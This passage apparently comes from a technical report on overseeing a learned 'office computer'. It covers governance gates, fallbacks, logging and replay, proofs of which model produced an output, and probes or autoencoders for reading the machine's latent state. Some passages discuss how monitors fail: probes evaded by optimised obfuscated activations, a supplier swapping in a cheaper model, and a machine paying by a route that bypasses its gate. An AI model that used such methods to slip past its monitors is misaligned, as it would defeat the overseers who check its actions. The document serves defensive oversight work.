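*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these elements in one system for robots. An AI agent can act only by requesting a "capability package", which contains a skill, such as grasping an object, and a description of its risks, required permissions and means of reversal. A separate governance layer checks whether the skill is permitted, can adjust or refuse the request, monitors the robot while it moves, and handles recovery. It can also send a request to a person for approval, and it records each decision.

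Tests of the design used a simulated robot arm mounted on a mobile base, with 1,000 randomised trials per method per task. In half the trials, the agent attempted something unauthorised. In the rest, something went wrong during a permitted action, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. The tests also covered recovery from failures such as a missed grasp or a blocked path. Two of the comparison methods were reconstructions of AutoRT and RoboGuard, published systems that check plans before the robot acts.

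| Method | Unauthorised actions stopped | Violations detected during action | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Fixed rules before action | 60% | 0% | 46% |
| Checks inside each skill | 60% | 35% | 58% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96% | 0% | 32% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96% | 0% | 38% |
| Full governance layer | 96% | 61% | 91% |

Checks before an action can't catch what goes wrong during it, and stopping a robot doesn't by itself fix the problem. When Qin and colleagues removed the recovery manager from the full system, the rate of successful recoveries fell from 93% to 31%.

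The 61% detection rate mostly reflects the researchers' own settings, because the simulation has no real detector. It registers violations at random, with probabilities that the researchers set between 30% and 90% depending on the environment. These settings average 60%. In a further test, they raised the probability from 0 to 1. Detection rose from 0% to 96%, and the share of violations after which the robot carried on unsafely fell from 80% to zero. They call this a trade-off with false alarms, but the test didn't measure false alarms, so its results give no reason to choose a setting below the maximum. The simulation missed three out of four cases of people coming too close, because most environments didn't use that signal by design.

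The test of human approval has a similar weakness. The simulation drew approvals at random, and the gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked one. This confirms that the gate works as programmed but is not evidence about human judgment. There were no false refusals because the simulation drew a sharp line between permitted and forbidden actions.

Qin and colleagues say their design may not fit a network that turns camera images directly into movements, because such a network never requests a named skill. Governance would then have to limit the movements themselves, for example their speed. A fully learned computer doesn't request named skills either, so governance would have to limit its outputs directly.

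### A safe fallback for the office computer

Qin and colleagues' system stops all actions by default if the governance layer itself crashes. Even for an office computer, which can't fall like a halted aircraft, this seemingly obvious choice can cause harm. Suppose the computer is moving a firm's payroll to a new bank, and the gate halts it after it has closed the old standing orders but before it has set up the new ones. Employees would then miss Friday's pay because the computer stopped.

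The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and it counts uncertain states as unsafe. A system can fail at its job and still be in a safe state, as when credit software wrongly refuses a loan. By this definition, a halted office computer is safe only if its unfinished work causes no harm.

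The firm could treat the bank move like a database transaction, in which either every change takes effect or none does. The machine would prepare the changes and a conventional program would make them all together, if both banks support it. Halting the machine before the program makes the changes would then do no damage. This works for payments that haven't left and files that haven't changed, but nobody can undo an e-mail that a supplier has read. A fallback can at best send a correction or alert an employee. TS 8200 says designers should carefully consider such irreversible side effects.

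The fallback could be a small conventional program that accepts no new work from the machine and handles unfinished work. Suppose the gate stops the office computer during its Friday run, after it has released 23 of 40 payments. The bank has confirmed 22, and the connection failed during the 23rd. The fallback checks that payment with the bank and doesn't repeat it until it has an answer. It leaves the other 17 unpaid and gives an employee a list of what is paid, unpaid and unclear. Wages and taxes still have to go out on time, so the firm would keep a separately approved schedule for them that the fallback can carry out by itself.

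ASTM requires a recovery function to accept only assured data, which rules out anything the office computer displays. All the information for recovery must therefore come from outside the machine, so the firm needs a conventional record of every open transaction from the start.

TS 8200 calls handing work to an employee a transfer of control. One controller releases a set of control points, the parts of a system where somebody can intervene, and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. Ideally, the transfer stays within reasonable limits of time and complexity and causes little interruption to either side. TS 8200 also warns that both the system and the person taking over may be uncertain about the situation. ASTM allows a human to serve as the recovery function but requires recovery to be available at the moment of switching, so an employee who is off duty and can't respond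 doesn't qualify.

Under TS 8200, an AI system can be controlled only if it represents its state to the controller well enough to allow control, and accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. The first condition is hard for a learned computer to meet because nobody can read its latent state. According to the specification, systems based on deep learning may always have states that their designers never identified. TS 8200 also treats the AI and the equipment that controls it as two systems working together, which suggests a way around the problem. A gate can cut the machine's connections even if the machine doesn't carry out instructions, and the outside record can represent the state of the firm's transactions without representing the machine's state.

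Returning control to the office computer may be harder than taking it away, because the computer's latent state dates from before the interruption. It may still list 17 payments as due, including some the employee has since made. The firm could restore an approved snapshot and feed in the current list of open invoices, while the gate continues to check every payment against the outside record. A person should probably authorise the return, which would also prevent chattering (rapid switching between controllers).

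Correspondence has no comparable fallback, because no verified program can answer a supplier's complaint. The gate can hold the reply until an employee can read it, and the delay usually does no harm. A reply that must reach a court by midnight can't be held indefinitely, so the firm should give the machine such work only when somebody is on duty to take over.

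## Recording and replaying what the machine did

An employee who takes over from the office computer needs to know what it has done, and an investigator may later need to know why. The firm's conventional transaction record is enough for the employee. It shows that €8,000 went to the wrong account at 10:42, but not which of the morning's e-mails had altered the machine's state by then. To find that out, the investigator can replay the run by starting the machine again from a snapshot (a stored copy of its latent state) and giving it the recorded inputs. Zhuge and colleagues propose an evidence boundary that relies on operators being able to do this, but don't specify what the record should contain.

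### What the record has to contain

To recompute $h_t$ and the next screen from the machine's two equations, the investigator needs the functions $F$ and $G$, a starting state, every input, the random draws, and the same arithmetic. The investigator also needs the gate's decisions, because they affect which inputs the machine receives next.

| Item | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|
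| Weight version, as a hash | Any difference in the replay could come from an update |
| Starting snapshot | The replay has to begin at the last known state, perhaps the day of installation |
| Every input, with its time | One missing e-mail can make every later state wrong |
| Random seeds | An unlucky draw looks the same as a change in behaviour |
| Numerical settings: chip, software, precision, batch size | Rounding differences look the same as tampering |
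| Gate decisions | Nobody can tell a payment the gate blocked from one the machine never proposed |
| Outputs | There is nothing to compare the replay with |

If the log contains every screen the machine displayed, the investigator can recover the state without the seeds by feeding those screens into $F$ instead of generating new ones. The seeds are still necessary for checking that $G$ produced those screens.

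Language-model agents already have logs of this kind. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that keeps each agent's history in an append-only log, where software can add entries but never change old ones. Each entry has a number and a time in milliseconds, and the system stores the entry before starting the action it authorises. Every action started before a crash therefore has a record, though its result may be unknown.

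Even this log is incomplete, because the system adds short notes to each request to suit the model that will receive it and doesn't store them. Eisenach and colleagues point out that reproducing a request exactly also requires those notes and the version of the software that formatted it. A firm could easily overlook these details until an investigation depends on them.

When L3M replays a run, it reads the agent's earlier reactions to events from the log instead of working them out again. A learned computer's replay should likewise read the gate's decisions from the log. If the gate uses a language model as its judge, running the judge again might produce a different decision, and the replayed machine could then react to a block that never happened. The replay also has to run with the bank and the mail server disconnected and use their recorded replies, because otherwise it could pay the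 invoices again.

### Snapshots and logged inputs

The simplest record would be a continuous series of snapshots. For a latent state of one billion two-byte numbers, saving one each second requires

$$10^9 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2\ \text{GB}, \qquad 2\ \text{GB} \times 86{,}400 \approx 173\ \text{TB per day}$$

Saving every step at NeuralOS's 18 frames a second would take 3.1 petabytes a day. For the world models that Lin saved and restored, one snapshot a second would take between 16 GB and 144 TB a day, depending on the size of the state.

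Saving a snapshot every hour and logging the inputs in between takes much less storage than saving a snapshot every second. The hourly snapshots take 48 GB a day. If keystrokes, mouse movements and e-mail text average 2 kilobytes a second, the inputs add 173 megabytes, making the total about 3,600 times smaller. To examine the payment at 10:42, the investigator loads the 10:00 snapshot and replays 42 minutes of inputs. *ReplayAudit* (2026) takes a similar approach to checking an outside firm's fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), using sealed records and recomputing selected stretches.

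The saving depends on exact recomputation. At 18 steps a second, those 42 minutes contain about 45,000 steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. A rounding difference in an early step may fade, or it may grow until the machine draws a different screen. Nobody has measured which is more common in a learned computer.

The firm can test its log before it has to rely on it by replaying from the 10:00 snapshot and checking that the result matches the 11:00 snapshot bit for bit. A match means the log very probably contains everything that affected the state in that hour. If the two differ, an engineer can look for the missing input or setting before the evidence is lost.

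### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting from the left, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The chips that run neural networks keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at a time.

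In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a language model's outputs for the same input vary mainly because the load on the server varies. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the arithmetic routines split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same batch gives the same results each time, but users can't control how many other people are using the server, so they see different results. The usual explanation had been that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, which is mostly wrong for language models.

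Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

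The way requests are batched can also change an agent's actions. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran 188 requests that required a model to call software functions, and two of the calls changed when only the arrangement of the batch changed. They also found that batching isn't the only cause, because one standard attention routine on Nvidia's H100 chip produced different outputs from run to run even when the model handled a single request. In one run, a small shift in a score at the 280th token reversed the ranking of two candidate tokens, and the text diverged from there.

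Deterministic inference removes these differences, and it slows serving much less than it once did. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version, an increase of 62%. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of the serving software SGLang later reduced the overhead to about 34%. The overhead can be far larger in particular cases. *CoRun* (2026) measured slowdowns of up to 36 times for individual matrix multiplications, and *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, because every other request had to use the slower routines too.

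Qi and colleagues avoid special routines by fixing the shape of the batch and padding each request to a set width. With ordinary batching, a request gave the same output in 53% of paired runs when the other requests in the batch changed. The output was always the same with fixed shapes. This increased running time by an average of under 1% in one common software package and 5% to 7% in another. The guarantee applies to one fixed installation, so it doesn't cover a different type of chip.

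Stored state can also change a model's scores. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define inference as deterministic if the same prompt and sampling state give bit-identical scores at every position, whatever else the server is doing. They tested the deterministic modes of two leading serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. With one small model, Gemma3-4B, all four configurations failed in every category of test. For example, the scores sometimes depended on whether the server reused its working memory from an earlier request or recomputed it. Vosti, their own server, passed all 5,488 comparisons. It has a machine-checked proof that each stored value equals the value recomputation would give, and a snapshot scheme needs that guarantee.

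A learned computer running alone on a chip would avoid most of the batching problem, since each step involves one screen, one action and one state of fixed size. Lin's exact restorations of world models support this inference. Hardware is likely to remain a problem for longer, because an investigator two years later needs the same type of chip and the old software. *ReplayAudit* mentions a possible solution called Hawkeye, a program that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor.

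### Checking that the recorded model produced the output

A replay helps an outsider only if they can trust the record. The company that supplies the office computer might run a cheaper model than the one in the contract, or an intruder might rewrite the log to hide a theft.

Hashes protect the log against later changes. Each entry $e_i$ gets a code that also depends on the code before it:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1}, e_i)$$

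where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function. If somebody alters Monday's entry, every code after it changes. The firm can sign the latest code each hour and deposit it with an outside party, after which nobody can rewrite earlier entries unnoticed. The method can't prevent false entries in the first place. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt comes from the very party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

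*Trusted hardware* removes some of that dependence on the supplier. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that modern processors and some AI chips offer remote attestation, which gives outsiders evidence that nobody has tampered with the code running on the chip. Song replies that the customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware instead, and that the method ties the supplier to particular chips.

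#### Recomputation with tolerance

An auditor with a copy of the model can repeat the computation and allow for rounding differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the supplier save a fingerprint of the network's last internal layer once every 32 tokens. The fingerprint contains only the 128 largest values, which rounding affects least, and takes 258 bytes instead of the 262 kilobytes needed for the full layer. The auditor runs the recorded text through the model, compares the result with the fingerprint, and accepts it if the differences stay below set thresholds. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different chips.

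Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect subtler changes such as quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save money. More fundamentally, a supplier could write any text, run the correct model over it, and submit a perfectly matching fingerprint. The fingerprint shows that the text and the internal values fit together, but it doesn't show that the model chose the text.

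Their remedy is to fix the random seed. At each position, the model gives every possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, and the sampling software adds random noise $g_i$, scaled by a temperature $T$. The token with the highest total wins. An auditor with the same seed knows the noise, so the auditor can predict the winner $\hat{t}$ and measure how far the recorded token $t^*$ falls short of it:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

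A gap of zero means that the tokens match, which happened more than 98% of the time in honest runs. Rounding can explain a small gap where two tokens nearly tied, but not a large one. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly using 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and their standard score could miss a slight change in temperature with a mixture of chips.

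This makes the method better at checking a supplier than at settling a dispute about one payment. A large gap at 10:42 would be strong evidence that something other than the recorded model produced the payment order, but a match would be only weak evidence that the recorded model produced it, because a slightly altered model often produces more than 95% of the same tokens.

Auditors can also check a language model's output faster than the model generated it, because the model writes one token at a time but an auditor can feed in the finished text all at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which used TOPLOC to check work done on strangers' computers, describes checking as up to 100 times faster than generation. An auditor can't replay a learned computer's steps all at once if $F$ needs $h_{t-1}$ to compute $h_t$. Hourly snapshots would help, because 24 chips could each recompute one hour of a day,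 and each recomputation would start without the rounding differences from previous hours.

The auditor doesn't have to repeat everything. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, proposes having the supplier commit to its records in advance, then checking a random selection by recomputing them on several different trusted machines. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the supplier commit to all the internal values of a run and then reveal only a few that the auditor picks. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full cryptographic proof with an older system, zkLLM. However, the security of the faster method rests partly on an assumption about how different models behave.

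#### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a supplier can show that a set of weights produced an output while keeping the weights secret. The supplier publishes a commitment to the weights once and attaches a proof to each answer. Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves outputs exactly but does not hide the weights. Figures for both systems come from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

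| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving cost relative to ordinary running | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
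| Covers random sampling | No | Yes |

The two cost ratios use different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable. Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents at public prices. Proving has become much faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model that FlashProve uses, while FlashProve, at 110 tokens a second, would take about nine seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published systems take 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token.

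Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, so a proof covers the real output only if the supplier runs that version. This affects the quality of the output. Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original at only 86% of positions, although its versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Song instead proves ordinary floating-point runs by checking a random sample of the computation against rounding limits. At Song's default settings, a supplier could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

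Nobody has yet proved that a learned computer carried out a step correctly. If proving took 50 times as long as running on the same hardware, a day would take 50 days to prove, but a disputed minute would take only 50 minutes. To let investigators isolate that minute, the firm could publish a hash of $h_t$ every minute and keep full snapshots hourly. An investigator would replay from the last snapshot to the start of the disputed minute, check the state's hash against the published one, and ask for a proof that the approved weights turned that state and the minute's inputs into the payment order. The proof wouldn't show whether the starting state was already corrupt, so somebody would still have to check earlier minutes, perhaps at random.

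### What rollback restores

Once the investigator has found the e-mail that changed the machine, the firm will want to undo its effect. Rollback restores an earlier snapshot, along with the matching weights and any files whose old contents the firm kept. In L3M, a rewind restores files from a separate journal of changes and adds a marker to the log, but deletes no log entries. The office computer should also keep its log entries after a rollback, because those from the undone period are the evidence of what happened.

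Rollback can't bring back anything that has left the firm. Eisenach and colleagues make this point about web requests and about files an agent has sent to another server. If a bank returns a misdirected payment, that is a new transaction, which depends on the bank and the recipient.

The firm could keep what the machine learned after the snapshot by restoring the state from before the fraudulent e-mail and replaying the rest of the day's logged inputs without that e-mail. This is risky because many of the later inputs were responses to what was on the screen at the time. If the machine now lists the suppliers in a different order, a recorded click on the third row selects a different supplier. The firm should therefore treat the result as a proposed update and test it before use.

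The same technique is safer as a way of finding causes. An investigator can replay the hour up to the payment twice in a sandbox, once with the suspect e-mail and once without it. If the wrong account number appears only in the first replay, the e-mail probably mattered. One pair of runs could mislead, because a small change in the input can change the output when two options are almost equally likely. The investigator should therefore repeat the comparison with many random seeds. In most other accidents, investigators can rarely rerun events with one cause removed. The ability to do so may be the greatest advantage of a machine whose whole working state fits in a file.

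### Logging duties in law

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified it. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and operators to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

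These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, which includes recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts and toys, that other EU safety laws cover. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, with common requirements and an information model for recorded events.

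Automated driving has more specific rules. UN Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, requires a data storage system that records the time whenever the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in use at the time of each event. A separate device, the event data recorder under UN Regulation No. 160, stores speed, braking and similar data for the few seconds around a crash.

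A car controlled by an end-to-end network could meet these recording rules without saving any of the network's internal numbers. That makes sense for the driving recorder, which is mainly meant to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. The event data recorder adds data on how the car moved, but neither device's data shows why the network steered the way it did.

A log of events at the machine's boundary may not achieve Article 12's wider aims. Suppose the office computer sorts job applications and, after 1,000 tasks, begins to rank graduates of one university lower. That could be a substantial modification. The log contains evidence of the change, since it records every application and ranking, but no entry marks it because it happened gradually inside $h_t$.

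The firm could create the missing entries by running a weekly drift test and logging each result as an event. A boundary log with such tests probably satisfies Article 12, which requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose and doesn't mention internal states. A boundary log alone seems unlikely to satisfy it for a machine whose behaviour can change without an update. No regulator or court has yet ruled on a learned computer, so this is only an interpretation of the text.

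Hourly snapshots would strengthen the position and need little storage. Six months of snapshots of a 2-gigabyte state take about 9 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. With exact replay, they would let an investigator recover the state $h_t$ at any moment in that period, including the moment when the machine used the salary file without producing an event. The investigator would still need a way to find the salaries among the billion numbers in that state. The snapshots would also contain any salaries and applications the machine had read, so the firm would have to guard them as closely as the original files.

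## Reading the latent state

Suppose an auditor has a perfect snapshot of the office computer from 10:42, when €8,000 went to the wrong account. The snapshot holds a billion numbers. One of them, 0.4127, has no name, unit or documented format, and it may mean nothing apart from the numbers around it. The auditor wants to know whether the machine was already preparing the payment a minute earlier, and whether the salary file was still in its memory.

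Researchers have several ways to answer such questions, but they developed almost all of them on language models. A language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, last only while it processes a piece of text, whereas $h_t$ persists from one task to the next. Expecting these methods to work on the office computer is therefore an extrapolation, and a fairly large one for some methods.

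### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that an engineer trains to detect a given fact in a network's internal numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the products and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The engineer collects states $h_i$ with labels $y_i$ (1 if the fact holds, 0 if not) and finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

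$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i)) \,\big]$$

which penalises confident wrong scores most. The network's own weights stay as they are.

Suppose the firm wants a probe for "a payment is being prepared" that raises an alarm before the gate receives any request. An engineer replays several weeks of work in a sandbox, copies the state every second, and labels the copies using the gate's log. A copy gets the label 1 if the machine proposed a payment within the next 30 seconds.

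Suppose, for simplicity, that the state has only three numbers and that training gives $w = (2, -1, 3)$ and $b = -2$. At 10:41:20 the state is $(0.3, 0.4, 0.1)$, so the total is −1.5 and the score is 0.18. Twenty seconds later the machine has matched the invoice to a supplier and the state is $(0.9, 0.2, 0.7)$, which raises the total to 1.7 and the score to 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, the alarm sounds 20 seconds before the payment, and an employee can look at the invoice in the meantime. If the alarm sounds and no payment request follows, the firm should check whether the machine has found a way to pay that bypasses the gate.

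This works only if the machine represents a payment before it proposes one. Language models do something comparable. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and watched its activations as it wrote the next line. Rhyming words, including "rabbit", were already active at the line break, before Claude began the line that ended in "rabbit".

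A probe with a billion weights and a few thousand examples can fit any set of labels, even random ones. The engineer therefore has to compress the state first, perhaps by averaging blocks of neighbouring numbers, and judge the probe only on weeks it wasn't trained on. The probe could still score well on those weeks by detecting Fridays, when the firm pays its suppliers, and it would then miss a fraudulent payment on a Tuesday. The examples need to include payments on other days, Fridays without payments, and moments when the machine reads an invoice but only files it.

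Google already monitors users' requests to Gemini with probes informed by the findings of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained on short prompts and conversations, then tested on prompts of up to about a million tokens, new conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

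| Classifier | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks over several turns | Missed attacks rewritten as stories | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99% | 63% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 88% | 36% | 43% | 0% |
| Attention probe, highest single scores | 0% | 3% | 4% | 44% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3% | 26% | 42% | 1.2% |
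| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6% | 14% | 21% | 0.7% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores, and a short malicious request hardly changes the average of a million tokens of harmless code. A machine that runs all day has the same problem. If the probe scores +5 during the 20 seconds it takes to prepare a payment and −1 for the rest of the hour, the hourly average is −0.97 and the probe raises no alarm. The highest average over any ten steps is still +5, and Kramár and colleagues settled on a probe that uses this kind of window. Using the highest single scores instead catches nearly everything, but it raises a false alarm on almost half of the long harmless prompts, because a longer prompt gives more tokens a chance to score high by accident.

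Probes also cost very little to run, because the network has already computed the activations. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge costs more than 10,000 times as much. Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars are wide. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cascade. The office computer's gate could also run a probe at every step and call its judge only when the probe's result is unclear, though the trade-off between misses and false blocks would remain.

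The last two columns of misses are more worrying for the firm, because the chosen probe missed a quarter of the gradual attacks and 42% of the stories. It works best against people who don't disguise what they want. An attacker with access to the network can evade a probe even more often. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) optimised inputs against a probe until it caught none of the attacks. A supplier can't normally do this without a copy of the machine. But the firm could cause the same failure itself by training the machine to set off fewer alarms.

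An auditor can't read some facts from a single direction in the latent state. According to Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* (2026), language models arrange the days of the week in a loop. A probe that measures how far the state points towards Friday gives Thursday and Saturday about the same score, so the auditor needs at least two directions to tell which day a task is due.

### Sparse autoencoders

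A probe answers only the question that an engineer thought of asking. A sparse autoencoder needs no question and no labels. It is a second network that rewrites a set of activations $x$ as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

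The first term keeps the copy $\hat{x}$ close to the original, and the second pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. For 4,000 activations, $f$ might have 50,000 entries, called "features", with only 50 active at once. A person or an AI names a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Feature 31,207, for example, might be named "bank account numbers".

The appeal for an auditor is the chance to find something nobody thought to look for. For example, if a feature became active only for invoices from a single supplier, it would deserve a closer look, even though nobody would have trained a probe for it.

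Anthropic (2023) argued for this method after its researchers found that individual neurons are a poor unit of study, because many respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of several neurons. An autoencoder is meant to separate these combinations into features. Some features clearly affect behaviour. When Anthropic boosted one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in answers that had nothing to do with it.

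The method then disappointed many of its users. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that different teams produced different features from the same model, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods on useful tasks such as lie detection. They can also score reasonably well on an untrained network with random weights, so a good score is weak evidence that the features describe anything a network has learned.

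The part of the office computer's state that the autoencoder fails to copy could matter most. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing common patterns, and one employee's salary is a rare, tiny detail. The auditor could therefore check every active feature, find nothing about salaries, and wrongly conclude that the state contains no salary information.

### How readable single neurons are

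Cammarata, who helped establish the premise behind autoencoders, disputed it in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons are readable as they stand. The best-known example of a mixed neuron, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it detects V-shapes. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 90% of these had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

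Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. It also isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, which still shows a large change: with modern tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, whose weights haven't changed since 2019.

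A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on November 10. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in another Qwen model at every step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to the neuron. In a harder test, the judge used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was removed, putting these simulated values into the model undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are mixed.

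Anthropic research fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the Bible. It contributes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer, which connects the two seemingly unrelated topics. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

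Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They used neurons to trace the circuits behind particular outputs.

The office computer's neurons are inside $F$ and $G$ rather than in $h_t$, but an auditor can still record all of them by replaying a single step from a snapshot. The number of neurons is more of a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token if its prediction error may rise by at most 2.9%. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so an auditor has about twenty times as many neurons to explain in the largest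 model.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, has two objections to the essay. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports the first, that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. The second concerns completeness and matters more for governance. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a sinister function when it fires together with a neuron for socks. At the firm, the descriptions of "invoice", "new account" and "end of month" could all be correct, and the auditor could still miss that the three together make the machine skip the second signature.

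Neurons are useful before anyone has a complete map of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons to detect harmful text without training anything. These neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For payments, where labels cost the firm almost nothing, a probe trained on labelled examples is probably the better choice. Neurons would help more with behaviour that the firm has no examples of.

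Engineers can also train a network to be readable from the start. In OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced nearly all of a model's weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections, which a person can follow. For simple tasks, such as closing a quoted string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, they then removed every part of the model the task didn't need. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than its equivalent in an ordinary model with similar overall performance. However, such a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of the same ability. That is too much for an entire office computer, but it might be practical for a small component that fills in payment orders.

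### Decoders that answer in words

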